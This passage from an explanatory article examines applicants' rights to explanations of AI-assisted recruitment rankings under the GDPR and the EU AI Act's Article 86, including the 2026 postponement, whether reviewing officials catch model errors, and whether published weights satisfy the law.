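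The ruling gives no such access to a private auditor, who needs the council's agreement to get it. If the council rents a closed language model, it can hand over its prompts, the replies and the weights it set, but usually not the network that produced the scores.

### The AI Act and the 2026 postponement

Many rankings fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a person really does make the decision. The EU's AI Act covers some of these. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, published by the European Commission, a person can demand an explanation from the organisation using the system, which the law calls the deployer. The right applies if three conditions hold:

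- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex includes systems for recruitment and for assessing people's credit. (Article 86 leaves out one category in the annex, critical infrastructure.)
- The decision has legal effects or similarly significant ones, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
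- No other EU law already provides the same right.

When Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies, the deployer has to explain clearly the AI system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision". The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so Article 86 can help an applicant even if an official genuinely reviewed the shortlist.

Article 86 doesn't define the "main elements", and people already disagree about how much they include. BEUC (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights, and must therefore disclose the system's purpose and the specific data used, among other things. BEUC campaigned for Article 86, but the text contains no such list.

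The timing is also uncertain. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the Act. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those classed as high-risk under EU product-safety laws. Legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

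The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. These contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, the requirements it must meet (including logs and human oversight), and the duties of the companies that supply and use it. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for that chapter, so Article 86 applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026.

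The applicant may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The right applies only if the system is high-risk, and the rules that make it high-risk are among those postponed. Her lawyer could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators left the article's date unchanged when they changed the others. The council's lawyer could answer that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027. Both readings fit the wording. If the applicant's lawyer is right, the council may owe the applicant an explanation more than a year before the Act requires the logs that would help it give an accurate one.

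A supplier that has lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market before a cut-off date can generally keep selling that type without meeting the postponed requirements, even after they take effect. This exemption ends if the design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside a recruitment system can change its scores and weights considerably, so it could matter a great deal whether this counts as a significant design change.

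### What the approving official can catch

Both Article 22 and the Act's requirement for human oversight rely on people being able to correct a system's mistakes. An official who receives only a ranked list of nine names can do little except accept it. The criteria, scores and weights give the official more to question, but the applicant's mistaken 4 looks as precise as the correct scores. To find the mistake, the official needs to see which jobs the model counted towards the score, and ideally which parts of the application it left out.

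A detailed table could also make the official trust the ranking more without making it easier to spot errors. The council can test this by planting mistakes in some shortlists and having officials review them with and without the table. It should count the two kinds of error separately. Suppose officials review 40 shortlists, 10 of them with a planted mistake:

| | Faulty shortlists rejected | Sound shortlists rejected | Correct decisions |
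|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 5 of 10 | 5 of 30 | 30 of 40 |
| With the table | 3 of 10 | 1 of 30 | 32 of 40 |

In this invented example, the table improves the officials' overall accuracy because they reject fewer sound shortlists. But they also catch fewer of the model's mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main reason for having them review its work. A survey asking whether the table made them more confident would not show this problem.

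### Would a list of weights be enough?

The council's weights would meet only some of these legal demands:

| What the law asks for | Do the weights provide it? |
|---|---|
| Which personal data the system used (GDPR) | No. "Experience, 0.5" doesn't reveal which jobs counted. |
| The procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | In part, if software used these weights to calculate the total. |
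| The role of the AI system (Article 86) | No. The same weights could go with scores from a person or a model. |
| The main elements of the decision (Article 86) | In part. The applicant also needs her scores and the reasons for them. |

The second row depends on how the council produced the ranking. If the language model chose the candidates itself and supplied the weights afterwards, the weights might not describe the procedure "actually applied". The council would then have much the same problem as Dun & Bradstreet, whose claim of equal weighting did not fit its own assessment.

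Showing how different data would change a result is an accepted way of explaining it under the GDPR, but this requires the scores and a new run of the model as well as the weights.

A letter that met these demands could still be short. It could tell the applicant that a language model scored her application, that software calculated a total of 5.8, and that an official approved a shortlist on which the lowest total was 6.5. It would add that the model gave her a 4 for experience based on two years in a council office, that it gave her a 6 in a test run that also counted her charity work, and that a 6 would have been enough for an interview. She would then know what to object to and what evidence to send.

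If the official had moved the fifth candidate above the fourth because of something in a reference, the letter to the fourth candidate would have to give that reason instead. The fourth candidate would still score 0.1 points higher under the weights, so the weights would no longer explain the council's decision.
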